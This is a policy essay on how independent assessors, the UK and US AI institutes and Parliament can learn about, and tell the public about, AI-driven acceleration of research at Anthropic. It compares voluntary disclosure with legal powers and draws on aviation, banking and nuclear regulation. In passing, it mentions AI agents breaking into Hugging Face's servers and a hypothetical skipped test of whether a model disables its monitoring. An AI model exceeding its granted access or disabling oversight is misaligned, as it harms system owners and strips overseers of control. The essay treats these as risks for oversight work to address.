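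Public-records law limits the confidentiality a government institute can promise. METR can promise an employee that it will keep her name out of its files unless a court orders otherwise. AISI is part of a government department, and under Britain's Freedom of Information Act anyone can ask a department for the information it holds. AISI could probably withhold most interview notes under the Act's exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence. But the Information Commissioner or a tribunal can overrule a department, and AISI can't waive the public's right to request information. American law has similar exemptions for classified material and confidential business information.

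OpenAI's 2025 contracts let an assessor disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as the assessor tries to limit the disclosure and allows OpenAI to take part in the proceedings. An institute could adapt this clause by agreeing to consult the developer before it releases a record, while keeping the final decision. It would still need to take full notes, even though it might have to disclose them, because an unrecorded interview is of little use if the company later disputes what was said. Before an interview, officials could explain to the engineer when the law might require disclosure, and they could store her name separately from what she tells them.

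## Who can answer the public's questions about what was found?

Anthropic knows more than any outsider about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and METR has seen a good deal of its evidence. METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026, but Anthropic had removed most of the supporting evidence. When a committee of MPs asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. AISI has advised the Prime Minister on the same question, though its officials can't freely repeat what developers tell them.

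If AI makes AI research much faster, AI could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has the tests and safeguards for them. The public can't judge the pace of research from product launches, because a developer may use a model internally for months without releasing it. Several groups know part of the answer, but each has a different reason for not sharing it.

| Who | What they know | What stops them telling the public |
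|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | The internal data and METR's full report | Fear of helping competitors |
| Anthropic's researchers | What AI does in their own work and where it fails | Duties of confidentiality to Anthropic |
| METR | The full report, private data and staff interviews | Anthropic's right to redact |
| AISI | Its own tests and what developers tell it | Confidentiality, civil service rules and ministers |
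| CAISI | Its own tests and what developers tell it | Federal secrecy law and the White House |
| MPs | The public report and Anthropic's letters | Anthropic's refusal to show them the rest |

### METR's investigation

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, surveys of staff, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages of the report describing two Anthropic researchers who met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

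*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. AISI usually has the opposite problem, since it can test a model but may know little about what happened inside the company that made it.

Anthropic's terms for this earlier project were also stricter than those it announced for METR's embedded team in October, which limit redactions to narrow categories. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

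### Twice as fast, with wide margins

METR's best-documented estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR placed each on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. With only the public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument harder, and only Anthropic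 could supply their scores.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was. The index measures tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so it is weak evidence about open-ended work such as deciding which experiment to run next.

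METR therefore relied on other evidence as well. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026.

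If the rate has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2. On that simple reading, AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The researchers had no firm way to separate AI's share from everything else that changed at a fast-growing company, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

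Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait a week for the training run, and the experiment may fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

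METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This may be the most important finding for the public, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. It is also one of the hardest to check. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

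### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's publications had suggested a slightly slower pace. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

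Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was. This matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this sort of acceleration, meant to prompt more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of the disagreement only because an outsider had read both versions and had the right to publish a view.

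METR had been able to give a fuller account of its criticisms in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) found that the evidence there didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the model's public record supported it. Readers can follow that argument and decide whether METR was too harsh, which they often can't do with the November report.

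### Byrne's letters to Anthropic

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. But she refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

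Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a copy in confidence by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't rule out showing it to a committee in private. No further reply from Anthropic was public by 5 December.

Anthropic has a serious argument against publication. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, said that a detailed account of what was driving the speedup risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That would worsen the risk METR had investigated. If the missing pages showed, for example, that one change to how AI agents run experiments accounted for a third of the gain,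 a rival could copy it within weeks, while most readers would learn little they could use.

The commercial reason and the safety reason justify the same redactions. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so it had a strong incentive to protect its methods even if they posed no danger. Byrne wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, since keeping rivals from learning how to speed up AI development could serve both its commercial interests and public safety. But White gave no way of telling which redactions protect the public and which protect only the company.

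Neither reason is a strong objection to sharing a confidential copy. A select committee can receive evidence in private and decide not to publish it. MPs do sometimes leak, and a hundred-page technical report passing among them and their staff would be less secure than a file on Anthropic's servers. The company could reduce that risk by letting members read the report under supervision, or by letting METR's researchers, whom it has already trusted with the same material, brief them orally.

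MPs would struggle to interpret it, though. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to fit it together. The committee would need a specialist adviser, or AISI, to read the report with them. Even then, it could tell the public only whether METR's conclusions seemed reasonable. That would still be useful, because nobody independent of both METR and Anthropic has publicly confirmed that they do.

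### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Six weeks before the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against relying on private judgements of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she proposed that outside investigators publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would then have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on hard scientific questions.

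She gave three reasons. Competitors can't easily share details in private, so publication is the main way they learn about one another's safety work. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from speed, could join the discussion. And readers could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had come fairly close to this standard, close enough that a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine".

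The acceleration report fell well short of it, probably partly because of its subject. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Other companies can learn to watch their own agents from an account of how agents broke into a server, but they could use an account of why Anthropic's research has sped up to speed up their own. Cotra's first reason for publishing, that other companies can learn from the report, is therefore Anthropic's reason for redacting it.

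Her other two reasons are stronger, and they don't require Anthropic to reveal its methods immediately. The company could release some of the figures after a year, when rivals would gain less from them, or give ranges instead of exact values. It could also let a second group of researchers analyse the same data without seeing METR's conclusions. If they also arrived at about 2, outsiders would have much better reason to believe that figure. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company would be assessing itself, so this wouldn't replace a second outside opinion.

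### What institute officials may say

AISI's staff are restricted in what they can tell the British public, though AISI may seem well placed to answer these questions because it knows several developers and has no product to sell. Its staff are civil servants in the Cabinet Office, and the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. If a disclosure damages national security, defence or international relations, it can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989, with a sentence of up to two years. AISI's confidentiality agreements with developers add further limits, and outsiders can't read those agreements.

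Suppose an AISI researcher has seen figures from another developer that suggest METR's estimate is too low. She may tell her director, who may tell ministers. She can't post the figures online or give them to Byrne on her own initiative, even if she thinks MPs are about to draw the wrong conclusion. If she believed AISI was misleading the public, she could complain under the Code to a senior official and then to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. That procedure is for misconduct, so it wouldn't help if AISI had honestly decided to keep a developer's information confidential.

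Under the Osmotherly Rules, the government's long-standing guidance, civil servants who appear before a committee give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their directions. They should be as helpful as they can, but they don't normally reveal their advice to ministers or offer personal views on policy. An MP who asks AISI's director whether the law is strong enough is therefore likely to hear the government's position, even if the director disagrees.

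CAISI's staff work under a harsher law, the federal Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a government employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who breaks it faces up to a year in prison and must lose her job. Classification rules also apply to much of CAISI's national security testing. An employee who thinks her superiors are hiding a danger can go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, but reporting it there does not make it public.

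Such rules serve a good purpose, because a developer would be foolish to give an institute a model with its safeguards removed if any tester could describe the results to a journalist. But the rules also mean that someone more senior has to decide what to tell the public. No published agreement specifies who makes the final decision when a report concerns a developer's model.

### A published letter and an unpublished framework

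Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for AISI's letter to him about self-improving AI to be made public, although officials' advice to a prime minister normally stays private. The letter was dated 29 November and appeared the next day, three and a half weeks after METR's report.

This is more open than anything the American government has done on the subject. The White House is keeping its framework for vetting models secret, and CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments in June. An American official who shared AISI's worries might have given the president the same advice without anyone outside government knowing.

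The contrast is a little less flattering to Britain than it looks. Burnham was campaigning for global rules on AI, and AISI's warning supported his case. A prime minister who found the advice inconvenient could have kept it private, and a request for it under the Freedom of Information Act might have been refused after months of waiting. AISI would be in a stronger position if it published such advice on a fixed date each year, whether or not it suited the government. The letter also gave the public a second expert judgement on acceleration, but no access to Anthropic's evidence. AISI may have seen some of that evidence, or may have relied on METR's public version like everyone else.

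### The hearing of 13 October

MPs had a chance to question most of the groups involved at a single hearing on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who both used to work at OpenAI, appeared first with Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher, and Geoffrey Irving. The second panel had one executive each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The third had Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

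Each panel was well placed to answer only some questions. Kokotajlo and Adler can speak more freely than current staff, but both left OpenAI in 2024, before the acceleration that METR measured. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist, but by October he was chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation he co-founded. He no longer spoke for ministers, but he still had to protect what he had learned in confidence.

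The developers' panel consisted largely of policy executives, who know what their company has promised and what it wants from the law. They are less likely to know why a training run failed or how much of last month's research an AI did. METR was still interviewing Anthropic's researchers that week, and those interviews informed an estimate that the company's policy chief could hardly have given MPs on the spot.

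The hearing did not settle what counts as an unsafe model, since the developers had no common definition. It also did not settle when the government would act. Six weeks later, the committee was still asking for evidence on the speed of AI research.

A select committee could learn more by inviting researchers by name. The two who worked most closely with METR would be obvious choices. Parliamentary privilege protects committee witnesses, so an employer couldn't sue a researcher in an English court over her evidence. She would have less protection in a phone call to AISI. Privilege wouldn't stop a company in California from dismissing or sidelining her, however. She could also ask to give some of her evidence in private.

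### Who works for whom

When the public can't see the evidence, it matters more whether the people who can see it are independent. METR takes no payment from developers, but its research depends on the access and free use of models that they give it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts quoted by NDTV saw as a threat to independence. If a report embarrassed Anthropic, the company might not invite METR back. METR still published the finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, which a timid assessor would probably have softened.

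METR also has a partnership with AISI and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Governments need METR's expertise. But if AISI, the AI Office and METR all warn about acceleration, they may be relying on the same few researchers and the same private data. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations.

People also move between the institutes and the companies. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left for a job at Anthropic in 2025. Lord Booth-Smith, the executive who represented Anthropic at the October hearing, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI. Sunak himself became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

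The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs warned that Sunak's appointments could be seen to give the companies unfair access and influence, and it barred him from lobbying the government on their behalf. Sunak replied that he would advise on broad strategy, not British policy, and give the pay to charity. The ban and his assurances deal with the most obvious abuse, but they can't remove the worry that an official who hopes for a job at a developer will be polite to it while she is still in government.

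No published evidence shows that any of these people softened a finding. There is also a good case for some movement, since former insiders know what to ask. Britain requires senior officials to get approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. It would also help readers judge the risk if a public register listed the past employers, shareholdings and job offers of everyone who works on a given evaluation.

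### Trust without evidence

The British public seems disinclined to leave the matter to companies. In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. These answers are about oversight in general. The survey predates METR's report, so it can't show whether redactions make people trust developers less, or whether many people have noticed them.

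The redactions have a clearer effect on close readers, who can keep the opinions they started with. thezvi took the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. A sceptic could as easily suppose that the missing evidence was ambiguous, and METR's remark about several plausible interpretations gives that view some support.

Outsiders can learn more from the reaction of METR's own staff. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After seeing the private data, most of the researchers believed the effect was large. That is decent evidence that the data are persuasive, though people who spend 11 weeks inside a company, talking mostly to its staff, may also adopt its staff's views.

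## Do legal powers make developers more candid or less?

METR can't fine Anthropic or delay its launches, yet it saw data that Anthropic refused to show a committee of MPs. Some people conclude from cases like this that a body without legal powers learns more than a regulator would. Others think developers volunteer information only until doing so harms their interests, so officials without legal powers will miss the facts that matter most.

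### Trust or compulsion

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper drawn up with people from industry, academia and civil society, recommended making AISI an independent statutory body but not a regulator. It argued that becoming a regulator would undermine AISI's trusted position with industry. An engineer who explains a failed test to an AISI scientist is helping with research, but if the scientist could use her explanation to fine her employer, the company might send a lawyer instead.

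In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary arrangement by pointing to its results, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He called AISI's access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally" and said he had seen no reason to redesign the institute, but seven months later AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

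Legal risk can keep companies from sharing information even when the risk is small. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this effect in competition law, where the possibility of a case may stop developers from sharing safety information with one another. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what the law allowed. A company's lawyers could be just as cautious about what its staff tell an institute that can impose penalties.

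The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that AISI's voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. The threat of law may also be part of why developers grant voluntary access. When OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let the US institute test their models, the economist Brian Albrecht called it "a very standard response to expected regulation" (GZERO Media, 2024). If he was right, a government that promised never to regulate would probably get less access.

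OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, which also pointed out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller ones. OpenAI's support weakens the argument that developers would treat any legal duty as hostile. But a company that supports a law can still be guarded in meetings held under it, for example by sending its lawyers to every one.

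### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal even unflattering facts without a law requiring it. Suppose four developers have each tested a model for the same fault, with scores from 1 (safest) to 4 (most dangerous). Each can prove its score but can't fake one, and the public knows that all four have scores.

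If nobody publishes, the public assumes that each model has the average score, 2.5. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 therefore publish to look better. The public then knows that the two silent developers have a 3 and a 4 and assumes 3.5 for each, so the developer with the 3 publishes too. Only the worst developer gains nothing by publishing, and the public can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

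Unravelling often fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that a company with bad evidence can then pretend to have none. Suppose each developer has only an even chance of having run the test, and can't prove that it didn't. Half of all developers have no score, and their models average 2.5. A quarter have a 3 or a 4, which average 3.5. If both of those groups stay silent, the public's estimate for a silent developer is:

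(½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3.5) ÷ ¾ ≈ 2.8

Saying nothing now makes a developer with a test result of 3 look slightly better and one with a 4 look much better. The public can't fairly treat silence as proof of a dangerous model, because most silent developers never ran the test.

Dye's version is closer to an AI institute's position, since an institute often doesn't know what tests a developer has run. Requiring developers to list their tests, even without the results, would restore some of the pressure to publish. But a developer that expects to have to reveal a bad result may prefer not to run the test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses companies and others that secretly choose what to learn before deciding what to reveal. A list would therefore work better if the law also required certain tests.

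How much a developer reveals also depends on what the regulator can do in response. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that unravelling can fail when the person receiving the evidence has only a few possible responses. If a regulator can only approve or ban a model, a developer needs to reveal just enough to get approval. Developers would have more reason to provide detail if the regulator could also order more testing, limit who uses the model or require closer monitoring.

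Delay can also make bad news less damaging. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence is dated reveals bad evidence only once it is too old to worsen anyone's view of the present. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had training problems in February and April, which fits this pattern, although the company may simply have needed time to understand them.

### The price of owning up

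Telling an institute about a fault can cost a developer more than hiding it. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a model it is about to release. It estimates that telling an institute carries a 10% risk of a leak costing $200 million and a 30% risk of a delayed launch costing $100 million, an expected cost of $50 million. It estimates that hiding the fault carries a 20% risk of discovery costing $150 million, an expected cost of $30 million. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the choice.

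| Situation | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20m + $30m = $50m | $30m | Hide |
| Delay risk falls to 5% | $20m + $5m = $25m | $30m | Disclose |
| Detection risk rises to 50% | $50m | $75m | Disclose |
| No risk of a leak | $30m | $30m | Neither |
| Delay risk rises to 60%, detection risk to 50% | $20m + $60m = $80m | $75m | Hide |

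Supporters of a trusted institute want to make disclosure less risky for developers, while supporters of legal powers want to make concealment riskier. Either approach can work. The last row shows why they disagree, because a regulator that can inspect records may also be able to stop a launch. Its powers then make both concealment and disclosure riskier, and the developer in that row still stays silent.

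Even with a perfect guarantee of confidentiality, the developer has no financial reason to prefer disclosure, because it still fears a delay. Small fines hardly change this. At the original 20% risk of detection, a $1 million fine, the most California can seek for one violation, would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study a general version of this problem, in which outsiders can only guess how much a company loses by disclosing. Disclosure becomes more common as the obstacles to it shrink, and companies can disclose fully even when they lose something by doing so. A developer will always lose something by admitting to a dangerous fault, but an institute therefore doesn't have to eliminate that loss entirely.

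The developer's calculation in the worked example leaves out harm to the public. If the fault could help someone kill thousands of people, that harm might far exceed the $150 million that the developer expects to lose. The example also assumes that the developer knows about the fault, makes only one choice and cares only about average cost. In practice, a developer deals with the same officials for years, and may disclose a fault because its leaders think that is right or because they want help fixing it.

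An engineer who reports a fault may lose her job even if the disclosure saves her employer money. SCL reports that former employees told MPs in October about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. A company's risk of being caught hiding a problem depends partly on whether its staff will talk, so a law that protects them can make hiding problems riskier without giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

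### Aviation: reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the company had no system for warning other airlines.

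The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the next year. It then decided that people would report more freely to NASA, the space agency. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, describes NASA as a buffer between those who report safety lapses and those who police aviation.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude by mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with her name, keeping no copy. The FAA promises not to seek the report or use it, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she reported within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five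 years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, with more than two million in total. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The totals are only indirect evidence of candour, because there are more flights now, filing online is easier, and nobody can count the mistakes that pilots didn't report. Still, people would hardly have sent in two million reports if they expected NASA to reveal their identities.

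NASA's success doesn't show that an institute without legal powers would do as well alone. NASA gives pilots a safe place to report, but the waiver that gives them a reason to do so is valuable only because the FAA can fine them and suspend their certificates.

Candid reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found 15,214 cases of aircraft flying close to helicopters there between October 2021 and December 2024. FlightGlobal reports that these came from voluntary safety data the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time. "The data was in their own systems," the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said of the FAA, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep'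 systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

The NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) lists six systems that held reports of such incidents, including NASA's, with different rules on who could see the reports. In its findings, the NTSB (2026) criticised the FAA and the army for not sharing and analysing data before the crash. Controllers had repeatedly warned of the danger. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that some FAA employees feared retaliation if they spoke to investigators on the record, and that managers had discouraged some reports because they made the facility "look bad".

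An AI incident-reporting system modelled on NASA's would suit modest mistakes, such as an engineer giving an agent too much access to a network. It would have trouble keeping reports anonymous. Thousands of pilots might fly at the wrong altitude, but only one company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and only a few people may know why a particular test failed. If it excluded accidents, as NASA's does, it would also miss the incidents that governments most want to hear about.

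For those, companies might respond better to a safe harbour, which reduces penalties if they come forward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one for developers that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The disclosure deadline would matter. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, so it would have missed a ten-day limit like the FAA's.

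### Banking: powers behind closed doors

Bank supervisors have the powers AI institutes lack, and they use them largely in secret. American examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and some work at the largest banks year-round. The law keeps their ratings and criticisms confidential, and the bank normally can't publish them without permission. A bank can also give its supervisor a privileged legal memo without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

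British financial regulators go further and require firms to volunteer anything about themselves that the regulators would reasonably expect to know. In 2010 they fined Goldman Sachs's London business £17.5 million, partly because it hadn't told them about an American fraud investigation. A similar duty for AI developers would cover bad test results that officials didn't know to ask about.

Direct evidence that secrecy makes banks candid is hard to find, because secrecy also hides the conversations between banks and supervisors. American courts have accepted the argument that supervision depends on frank communication, but they didn't measure the effect. The known failures show that legal powers don't guarantee candour. After JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, a Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the trading unit out of regular reports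 to its supervisor. For a time, the bank had also stopped sending daily profit figures for its investment bank, citing fear of leaks.

Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank failed in a different way. Supervisors knew a good deal about the bank's problems but didn't force it to fix them in time. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The criticisms were confidential, so most depositors learned about them only after the collapse.

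An AI regulator could copy the combination of strong access and legal secrecy, but it would have less to measure. Banks report capital and losses under common accounting rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. A supervisor can tell a bank to hold more capital, but an AI regulator has no equivalent number to raise when it doubts a developer's claims about deception.

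### Nuclear power: inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. The owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The owner also may not punish workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. An inspector can therefore stop a mechanic in a corridor and ask about a faulty valve, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors have to start from a list of approved interviewees.

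The nuclear industry also has its own confidential channel. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate the findings privately. The institute gave reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC didn't publish them. A campaign group sued for copies, and in 1992 an appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, partly because publication could stop companies from volunteering such material. The NRC could have demanded the reports but chose to rely on voluntary submission, which suggests that even a strong regulator thought it might learn more that way.

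Neither the inspectors nor the private reports prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity several inches wide into the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The company had given the NRC false information when it argued against shutting down early for an inspection, and it later paid $28 million under an agreement with prosecutors. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the agency's decision to let the plant keep running.

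AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that would help an inspector. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governance can focus on five to ten companies. Staffing also looks manageable, since six inspectors at each of the five leading developers would come to 30 people, fewer than a third of AISI's technical staff.

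A nuclear inspector knows how thick a reactor's lid should be, but nobody has an equivalent specification for a frontier model. An inspector based in a developer's office would also miss a good deal without access to code, logs and Slack. A British inspector could not make an American developer let her in.

Aviation, banking and nuclear power show that confidentiality and legal powers can work together, and that a regulator may fail to act on what it learns. They don't show how candid companies would be with an institute that had no regulator behind it, because pilots who talk to NASA are still regulated by the FAA, and banks and nuclear plants need a licence to operate.

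### Should the tester also enforce?

The BIST Committee wants AISI to test models and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. In the worked example, this split could combine the two changes that favour disclosure. If talking to the institute carried only a 5% risk of delay, and the regulator's powers raised the risk of detection to 50%, disclosing would cost the developer $25 million and hiding would cost it $75 million. The split works only if the developer believes that the institute won't pass everything it learns to the regulator.

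The Tony Blair Institute suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The guardian advises on the use of health data in England, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. But the institute had earlier proposed a national AI laboratory that would serve as the "brain" of a regulator. It expected AI to need "an unusually close combination of research and regulation" (*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*). The two proposals are compatible, but the first would separate scientists from enforcers more than the second.

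ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI itself the regulator. That would avoid hiring a second team of scarce experts, and the people who found a danger could act on it at once. The collision in Washington is also a reason not to separate the two roles too much, since warnings held in several systems did little good when nobody put them together.

Separation can also leave a tester without much influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The requirement then depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time, and a developer has little reason to answer its questions quickly. A separate regulator with the power to extend the deadline would remove the advantage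 of answering slowly.

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, so that Ofcom can use its powers earlier. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, argued that legal gateways for sharing information would stop technology companies from playing one regulator off against another, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. But the more freely AISI and a regulator can share information, the less reason an engineer has to treat AISI differently from the regulator.

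Suppose an employee of an AI developer tells AISI that her team skipped a test of whether a model disables its monitoring. Under a ban as strict as the FAA's, the regulator couldn't use her remark or anything derived from it, so AISI couldn't even suggest which record the regulator should request. If AISI could share everything with the regulator, her remark might start an investigation the next day, and her colleagues would learn to say less.

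A workable rule would let AISI tell the regulator which model and which risk to examine, but not which engineer raised the concern or what she said. The regulator would use its own powers to get the test schedule and logs, and could penalise the company only on that evidence. If lives were in immediate danger, AISI would pass on everything relevant, and it would explain this exception before each interview. As with Apollo's requests for attestation, the regulator's sudden interest in one test could still point to the engineer who mentioned it, so she would also need legal protection from retaliation.

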